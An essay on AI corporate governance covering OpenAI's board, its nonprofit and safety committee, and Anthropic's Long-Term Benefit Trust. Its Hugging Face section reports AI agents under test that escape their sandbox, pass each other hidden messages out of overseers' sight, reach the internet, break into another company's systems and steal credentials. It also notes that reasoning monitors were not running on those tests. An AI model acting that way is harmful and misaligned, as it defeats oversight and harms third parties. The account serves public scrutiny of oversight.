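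Tallarita therefore expects little from clever company structures alone. A firm serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", he writes in a passage quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). But a company that truly ruled out the pursuit of profit would struggle to compete for funding with rivals that did not. He recommends directors with more varied views and more time for the job, and he wants legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation for the gravest risks.

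### A badly handled dismissal

The old board also made its own position much worse. Although it had a 52-page document, it gave the staff only one sentence about candour. It did not prepare Microsoft or the employees for the dismissal, and it went through two interim chief executives in three days. The signatories of the staff letter complained that the directors had never provided evidence for their allegations, and even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, promised to investigate how it had dismissed Altman, according to PYMNTS. WilmerHale found that the directors had thought removing Altman would ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

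The board had a case for moving quickly and in secret. Altman's standing with staff and investors was very high, and he would have had time to rally them if he had heard that the board was gathering evidence against him. But the directors did not need to stay nearly silent after the vote. They could have published a summary of their reasons that Friday without naming executives.

That probably would not have saved them. Murati and Sutskever knew the complaints about Altman better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. By Monday, however, OpenAI's survival was at stake as well as Altman's job. The board might have avoided that situation if it had given clear reasons and had a willing successor on the first day.

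Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the problem was more fundamental than the board's clumsy handling of the dismissal. They warn that directors who guard a mission may do too much to protect it, because they answer to nobody and have no incentive to weigh the consequences, whereas most critics worry that such directors will do too little against commercial pressure. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would stop sales through its Israeli licensee. In the dispute that followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

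OpenAI's directors also put the investors' money at risk and ended up with less influence over the mission than before. Many of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left. Fried and Reiter suggest that this kind of risk can explain why Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of its stockholders to dismiss the guardians of its mission. Their evidence is only two failures, though, and one of those boards had worked for about twenty years. If poor judgment brought down OpenAI's board, the remedy may be more modest than letting investors remove it. Directors can keep a written record, take advice, line up a successor and know how the staff are likely to react. Fan and Nguyen propose legally requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board, which would at least give some directors a defined job and a reason to follow the company's work closely.

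### Whether the dispute was about safety

WilmerHale's finding seems to make the episode less relevant to AI risk. The board did not try to stop a model, so nobody knows whether staff and investors would have revolted if it had. Employees might have accepted a delay that the directors could justify with test results, or they might have reacted as they did to the dismissal, since a delay could also have lowered the value of their shares. The evidence does not support citing November 2023 as proof that money always beats safety.

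But trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary implies. A board of part-time outsiders cannot test a model itself, and relies on the chief executive and the staff to tell it what the company is building. If the directors think that the chief executive misleads them, they cannot rely on what they hear about safety either. McCauley testified that the board increasingly doubted whether it was exercising meaningful oversight, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get "a lot higher". The directors could have concluded that they were unable to do the job the nonprofit existed to do, even if they had no objection to any particular product.

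Murati's example belongs to both categories. If her account is right, Altman said something false about whether a model had to pass a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be harmless. He was assuming the facts as Musk's side presented them, but his point about boards holds either way, because the directors' ability to find out whether a model is safe is a separate matter from its safety.

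OpenAI's old board learned much of what it knew because Sutskever decided to confide in it, and by his own account he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Other boards therefore have reason to arrange their own sources of information before they need them. Directors can insist on meeting safety staff regularly without the chief executive, and on seeing test results as the testers wrote them.

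## OpenAI's safety committee after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The nonprofit gave up much of its control over the business but kept a committee that can halt the release of a model. The ethics boards at Google, Axon and Meta had no such power over products. It is also easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, since most of the old board lost their seats after dismissing him in 2023. The committee faced its hardest test so far in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during internal testing.

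### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors misused its assets, so American states supervise charities. OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, even if the nonprofit holding them is incorporated elsewhere. Either official could have sued, arguing that OpenAI was selling charitable assets too cheaply or abandoning its purpose. Such a lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for years.

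Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 after news of the plan. Under the version OpenAI published that December, the new corporation would run the business while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed the plan, points out that the attorneys general would also have lost most of their authority over the business, because they supervise charities and not ordinary companies.

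Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change its restructuring plan, and in May 2025 the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings hired a financial adviser to help judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. In late October both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, in return for about twenty commitments from OpenAI.

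### What the memorandum requires

The Californian commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on behalf of the nonprofit. Under its most unusual term, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not investors' interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

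A director therefore may not vote to release a risky model to avoid losing customers during a delay. This rule goes well beyond what Delaware law requires, but it is hard to enforce. Outsiders rarely know why a director voted a certain way, and a director who favours a release can usually argue that people will benefit from the model. The rule also does not cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example.

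The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum describes its power as "sole" only for appointments. A two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This is a fairly weak threat for now because the nonprofit received about 26% of the shares. If each share carries one vote, investors would need roughly nine-tenths of the rest to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes.

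The nonprofit exercises its main power over models through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 and made it an independent oversight body later that year, ThePrint reported. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety practices in developing and releasing models, and the company must give it a contractual right to approve actions related to those practices. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. The chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. This partly addresses a weakness of the old board, which depended heavily on what the chief executive chose to tell it.

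OpenAI also cannot abolish these arrangements as easily as Google abolished its ethics council. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or gives up its right to appoint directors.

Still, much of the protection depends on the nonprofit's own directors. They can give up the special shares that give the nonprofit its control. They have to tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but they don't need his permission. Kolter has no guaranteed term as chair. The memorandum sets no penalties for a breach, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade a judge. Bonta and Jennings had more leverage before October 2025, because OpenAI then needed them not to sue.

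The nonprofit also lost the caps on investors' profits and its right to govern artificial general intelligence once OpenAI builds it. In exchange it got shares worth about $130 billion and a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases. By December 2026 the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which reposted a New York Times article. The committee's members are not allowed to consider investors' returns, but they serve a charity whose wealth depends on the company's value.

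### Elon Musk's lawsuit

In his lawsuit, Musk, who helped found OpenAI, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring and remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case on 18 May 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

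The restructuring therefore stands, but the verdict does not settle whether it was a proper use of a charity's assets. It also leaves the two attorneys general best placed to enforce OpenAI's commitments. The trial had one lasting benefit for outsiders, since several directors, including Kolter, had to answer questions under oath.

### The committee's requests for delay

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for more data before its final review, which had ended up delaying a model too. The committee had met no pushback when it used its authority, he said. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a report on OpenAI's first year under the new rules and calls it encouraging.

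Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that an AI developer's internal overseers can delay a product. OpenAI's committee asked for delays and got them, whereas Axon announced its Taser drone against its ethics board's advice. Kolter was also under oath, although OpenAI, as the defendant, had an interest in showing that the nonprofit was in charge.

The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and over what concern. Without these details, the public cannot tell how much the committee can do. The company could accept a week's delay to finish tests much more easily than a three-month delay while a competitor launches a rival product. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything the company would find hard to accept. The committee does have a broad remit. Kolter said in an Associated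 Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the four-person panel deals with the whole range of safety and security issues, not only "existential concerns".

In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of a new model in its Astra series, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This suggests that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a product at its own expense. But the announcement came two months after an embarrassing security failure, when management had its own reasons to be careful, so it is not evidence that the committee could have stopped the model if management had wanted to release it.

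### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. AI agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

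During OpenAI tests in May, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation, repaired the service and resumed testing within days. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. The agents soon got back onto the internet, and over the weekend of 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

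Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders itself and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI says that one of its security alerts went off on 19 July, that its investigation led to Hugging Face the next day, and that it told Hugging Face and then the public on 21 July. But according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California's Attorney General has since filed over the incident, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to realise that its own models were responsible.

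Much less is known about the committee. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, it said that the committee was overseeing the review and that staff were regularly briefing it on new security controls (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June, or whether the committee had a say in restarting the tests in July. The committee seems unlikely to have known much, because its members are part-time directors and even the company's security leaders did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

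The incident also exposed a limit to the committee's best-known power, which is to halt releases. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have insisted on closer monitoring of internal tests. OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. The company later found that the current version of these systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A rule requiring such monitoring on every test might therefore have prevented the attack, but the committee would first have had to find out that some tests went without it.

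OpenAI responded with restrictions that delayed its work. It paused some training of models intended for release, moved staff to safety and security work, and promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For its more capable models, it now requires the monitoring that was missing in July. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its August account of these steps. If the committee approved the restart, OpenAI could have strengthened its case by saying so.

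Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). California's lawsuit names both the company and the Foundation, the nonprofit meant to supervise it, so the Foundation may have to defend its own conduct in court.

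### Overlapping boards, conflicts of interest and missing staff

The strongest criticism in the September 2026 report by the coalition Not For Private Gain concerns the overlap between the two boards. At the time, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors means little if the same people would have to remove themselves. Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties to each, which may help them notice a conflict but does not give the nonprofit anyone with a different point of view.

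The report also lists business ties for six of the ten. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that buy from OpenAI. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, and Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

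Some of these ties are more worrying than others. The chief executive of a bank that uses OpenAI's products has little reason to want a dangerous model released, and the tie might even make him more cautious. A director who owns part of a supplier gains more directly when OpenAI grows. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgment, so OpenAI can meet the requirement by interpreting "independent" loosely.

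The coalition also found no sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help it supervise the company, though it had hired people to give away money. It still had no chief executive. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Boards generally supervise other people's work, and it would make little sense for a charity to duplicate the company's laboratories. But a committee without its own staff has to rely on the people it supervises to tell it what to worry about, and in July those people had missed the warning signs themselves.

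OpenAI has also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The OECD's entry dates this to after the Hugging Face attack, while *OpenAI Report Card* dates it to just before. Spreading the work across several teams might bring safety closer to everyday engineering, but it may also make it harder for a committee of outsiders to know whom to ask.

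The nonprofit could fix the staffing problem without the company's agreement. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. The directors could use this clause to get the committee a few full-time investigators with access to test results and internal incident reports. If they have not done so, part of the reason may be that nearly all of them also direct the company that would have to meet the demand.

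### Paul Christiano's appointment and later steps

On 9 September OpenAI answered part of the criticism by appointing Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The distinction matters because the memorandum required a second director who served only the nonprofit, and the deadline was about six weeks away.

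*OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the "bare minimum". That is fair as a count of directors, since two of the eleven are now off the company's board, but it undervalues the choice of Christiano. OpenAI could have met the requirement with a retired executive who knew nothing about AI and never joined the committee. Christiano has the expertise to question what engineers tell him, and he has openly criticized the industry, OpenAI included, saying it was not on a path to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). When the Foundation announced his appointment, it argued that its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

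Christiano and Kolter still depend on colleagues who serve on both boards, whose votes they may need to halt a release. The nonprofit's other directors could also outvote them on who sits on the committee. However, trying to push either of them out would attract attention, and Christiano is well enough regarded that his resignation would hurt OpenAI. Axon's advisers had similar influence because they could resign, but they could use it only once.

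On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. The assessments could give the committee a source of information other than management, as an outside auditor does for a board's audit committee. But an audit committee hires the auditor itself, and OpenAI's pilot would be a stronger check if the nonprofit chose the assessors and received their findings directly.

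### The first annual report

The memorandum also requires the company to publish a report on progress towards its mission "at least annually". Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that none had appeared, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The memorandum gives no exact date for the first report, but the plain meaning of the requirement suggests it is late.

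The coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to publish the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, and to explain how the company interprets "safety and security". It also asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers and what it had learned about the agents before the attack, and to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief has told staff to expect in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker. If it does not, Bonta can ask the court in San Francisco to enforce the reporting requirement, though the memorandum contains very little detail about what the report must include.

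## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answers to a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees own no shares in the company and do not sit on its board. The trustees choose and remove a majority of the directors, and rely on those directors to intervene. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees cannot halt a release themselves. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. As part of the listing, the company gave its founders and staff new votes, which affect the trust's power.

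### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created the trust in 2023. Its directors were free to give up some profit for the mission, but they were elected by investors and founders. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted to give directors a reason to use that freedom, especially when a decision would affect people far outside the company. It created Class T stock for the trust alone, which earns no money but lets the trust elect directors. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that the number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four of them.

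The trust has the same purpose as the company, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Humanity cannot go to court to enforce the trust, but Morley and colleagues write that the company can, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Stockholders are more likely to sue trustees who cost them money than trustees who do too little.

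Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic (2026). Stokel-Walker reports that the founders helped choose the first five trustees. That group included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Only Neil "Buddy" Shah was still a trustee in October 2026. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. The fifth seat was empty.

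The short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who does the job badly. They also mean a trustee who falls out with the others can be gone within a year, and the company can comment on the successor.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. Only Class A is on sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in the profits? |
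|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (a single share) | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The trust (a single share) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
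| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class F share lets the founders decide every ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic cannot dilute this control by selling more stock. Lichtenberg reports that the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company by the filing's figures. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that wealth, but they would keep control after doing so. Founders at Alphabet and Meta also hold extra votes, but they must keep a substantial number of shares to stay in charge.

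The founders' power has limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Outside shareholders, who normally cannot change any result, could then decide a question that divided the founders. The share also lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Investors would then need years to replace the directors they elect. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would have the most influence over the company.

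Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest backers, cannot vote in its elections, but they have other ways to apply pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus and found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long delay to a major model could therefore cost Anthropic investment as well as sales. Rijo also found that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes two charities' shares under agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

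Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its usual rules, including one that requires independent directors to handle board nominations. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on the nominating committee. Her seat there does not let her pick the trust's four directors, but it is odd that a structure meant to keep overseers independent of management has given a senior manager a role that most listed companies reserve for outsiders.

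### How the founders, staff or investors could overrule the trust

The founders' 50.1% does not by itself allow them to overrule the trust, because it applies to general shareholder votes and the prospectus excludes the trust's directors from those. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator who supports strong safety measures, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he counts this among the filing's ten most important points.

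The staff would vote through their Class E shares, whose limited powers reportedly include a say over certain directors. Accounts of these shares differ. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), published a month before the filing, described them as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) describes them as a vote on specified protections. Both descriptions fit Mowshowitz's if the staff's votes matter mainly when the founders and the trust disagree, which would make the staff the swing voters. They would not be neutral, since management hires them and many own stock. Rijo reports that they also lose their Class E shares if they join a rival.

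Since 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders has also been able to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The threshold is reportedly 85%. A figure of 75% is also cited, but the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates it to before November 2025. Even then, 75% was the threshold for only one of two alternative routes, and some classes of stock did not count towards it.

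Which shares count can matter as much as the percentage. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the 85%, nobody can reach the threshold without them, and they would need about 70% of the other votes. If only ordinary shares count, outside investors could get much closer on their own, because the founders hold only about a tenth of the company, although their share of the votes would be larger excluding non-voting stock.

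Until recently outsiders could not check such terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found no provision in the company's charter, as it stood on 7 October, that let shareholders override the trust. Its author inferred that the mechanism must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public. On 22 October *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement along with its prospectus, so claims that the trust agreement is secret are out of date.

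Popular AI points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They work through the directors they choose and the advice they give, so Bilanz overstated the trust's formal power when it reported that the trust can block important decisions. The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. This gives the trustees time to act through the board but does not give them a veto.

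### An example: the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose Dario Amodei decides to release a new model in a week. It has passed the tests in Anthropic's safety framework, but the trustees have seen results suggesting that it could help criminals break into hospital networks, and they want him to wait three months.

The trustees may not have got even this far, because the old charter's warning rule covered the transfer of a model, and selling access to customers may not count as a transfer. Their best source of information would probably be the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had put both on the board.

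On Tuesday the trustees ask Amodei to wait. They cannot order him to, so if he refuses, they call the four directors they elected. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board. But Delaware law puts the board in charge of management, so a majority of directors can order a delay and dismiss a chief executive who ignores it. If the four directors agree with the trustees, they can outvote the other three. The directors can meet by video, so they could stop the release by Thursday.

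An empty seat would change the result by leaving three directors on each side. Under the charter that loops described, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei would get his release.

The trustees would also have a problem if one of their four directors sided with him. Directors owe their duties to the company and do not have to obey the trustees. The vote would then be four to three for the release. Removing the dissenter would only produce a tie, so the trustees would also need a replacement before the following Monday. They might manage that if they had somebody ready, but if they had to start looking, the model would be on sale long before they finished. A listed company must also disclose such changes within days, and the trustees would have to explain publicly why they had removed an experienced director over a single vote.

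If the trustees succeed and the founders want to reverse the decision, the founders would need the support of the staff or the investors' supermajority, because using the Class F share to replace the other three directors would not help them. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, and a listed company normally has to prepare and send out voting documents first. This would probably take several weeks, unless the company's rules allow a quicker vote in writing. The trust could therefore delay a release for about that long against determined founders, but it would need the staff's support, or at least their indifference, to get its three months.

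Amodei could also release the model on Wednesday, before the board meets. The directors could order him to withdraw it, since customers use Claude over the internet and have no copy of their own, but they could not undo any attacks that had already happened. A rule giving the board a fixed number of days to object before any major release would close this gap.

Shareholders who lost money from the delay could sue, but they would probably lose under the business judgment rule. The greater danger for the trust would be a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in November 2023. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and also vote with the founders against the trust. They might equally side with the trustees, and a founder who expected that would have a good reason to accept the delay.

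### What the trust has done so far

The trust's best-documented work is appointing directors. It chose Liddell, Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and technology executive Jay Kreps. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, the trust's appointees held four of the seven seats. Kreps resigned the next month, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty on 7 October. So for about five months the trust did not use its right to appoint a majority, and Amodei could have broken a tie in his own favour.

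The trustees may have had good reasons to wait. A suitable director has to understand the business, have no stake in a competitor and be willing to take on a very demanding job, and the trustees may have preferred an empty seat to a poor choice. But they could have kept a list of candidates or appointed someone for a few months. It was a bad time to leave the board evenly split, because the company was preparing for one of the largest stock market listings in history and releasing ever more capable models.

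The trust has also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined in January 2026 but was no longer a trustee by October. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, although Lichtenberg dates it to June. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined in October. Half the trustees had therefore served for less than six months when the company listed.

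Less is known about the trust's influence on Anthropic's models. It reportedly encouraged the company to limit the release of its powerful Mythos model. If so, the trustees were paying attention to the right kind of decision. But encouragement is not binding, and Anthropic may have been planning a limited release anyway. The episode would be better evidence of the trust's influence if the company or the trust disclosed what management first proposed and what changed after the trustees gave their advice.

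The trustees have one regular chance to speak in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish the report every year, which is more often than Delaware law requires. However, the company assessed its own progress in the report, against goals it had set itself. The trustees could make the commentary more useful by listing the decisions on which they advised the company and saying whether it took their advice.

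### Whether the trust is too weak

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The stockholders could apparently overrule the trust, change it or abolish it, and nobody outside the company knew how many it would take. An investor who wanted higher profits might buy enough shares, get rid of the trust and replace the management.

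The listing has answered part of this objection. The trust agreement is now on file, and public shareholders cannot win a general vote against united founders however many shares they buy. If the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, a hostile investor could not remove the trust without their help either. The objection now applies mainly to the founders and staff, who could act together against the trust. Anthropic's defenders can reply that these are the people most committed to its mission, and that seven founders and thousands of employees are unlikely to agree to overrule the trust unless it has done something foolish. But OpenAI's staff were also supposed to be committed to a mission, and nearly all of them sided with the chief executive within three days. Founders and staff also have the most to gain from a rising share price. They would find the trust easiest to overrule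 when they were all making the same mistake, which is when it would be most useful.

The lawyers who designed the trust saw the power to overrule it as a safeguard. Nobody had tried this at a similar company, and the founders could not be sure that the trustees would use their power well. Ben & Jerry's illustrates the risk. Its independent directors "couldn't easily be removed", Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026), and seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in the dispute over its sales in Israel. Overcautious trustees who blocked every model could ruin Anthropic without making the world safer, since its competitors would carry on.

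This is a good reason to allow the trustees to be overruled, but not necessarily quickly or by insiders. For example, Anthropic could require the founders and staff to vote twice, six months apart. The trustees could then hold back a dangerous model long enough to test it properly, and the founders and staff could still eventually overrule them if they were being unreasonable. The company could also let an outside body, such as a court or a state official, decide whether the trustees had abandoned their purpose.

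Frazier calls Anthropic's structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could have helped preserve the mission, or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Most of those trustees have since left, which weakens the concern about independence. Other trustees chose the replacements, although the company also had a say.

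Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees in October had made a career of AI research. Trustees need that expertise less for choosing directors than they would for judging a model, and Bernanke probably knows more than most AI researchers about making decisions in a crisis with poor information. But in the example above, the trustees had to recognise a dangerous test result and be sure enough of their judgment to overrule a chief executive who understood the technology far better than they did. The trustees could fill the empty fifth seat with someone with expertise like Christiano's, or hire a few technical advisers who report only to them.

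## Shareholder votes on AI at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders of Anthropic, and the same has been true for years at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google. Amazon has only one class of shares, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, owns less than a tenth of them. Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon vote every spring on proposals about AI and many other subjects. The AI proposals are nearly always advisory and fail by wide margins. Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise a company, which is slower and harder but has won larger concessions.

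### How a proposal gets onto the ballot

Most shareholders do not attend annual meetings. They vote beforehand by proxy, authorising someone, usually the company's management, to cast their votes as they instruct. The company sends them a proxy statement listing the proposals to be voted on. Since 1942 a federal regulation, now called Rule 14a-8, has let ordinary shareholders add a proposal of their own. A shareholder qualifies after holding $25,000 of stock for one year or $2,000 for three. The proposal and the argument for it may not together exceed 500 words.

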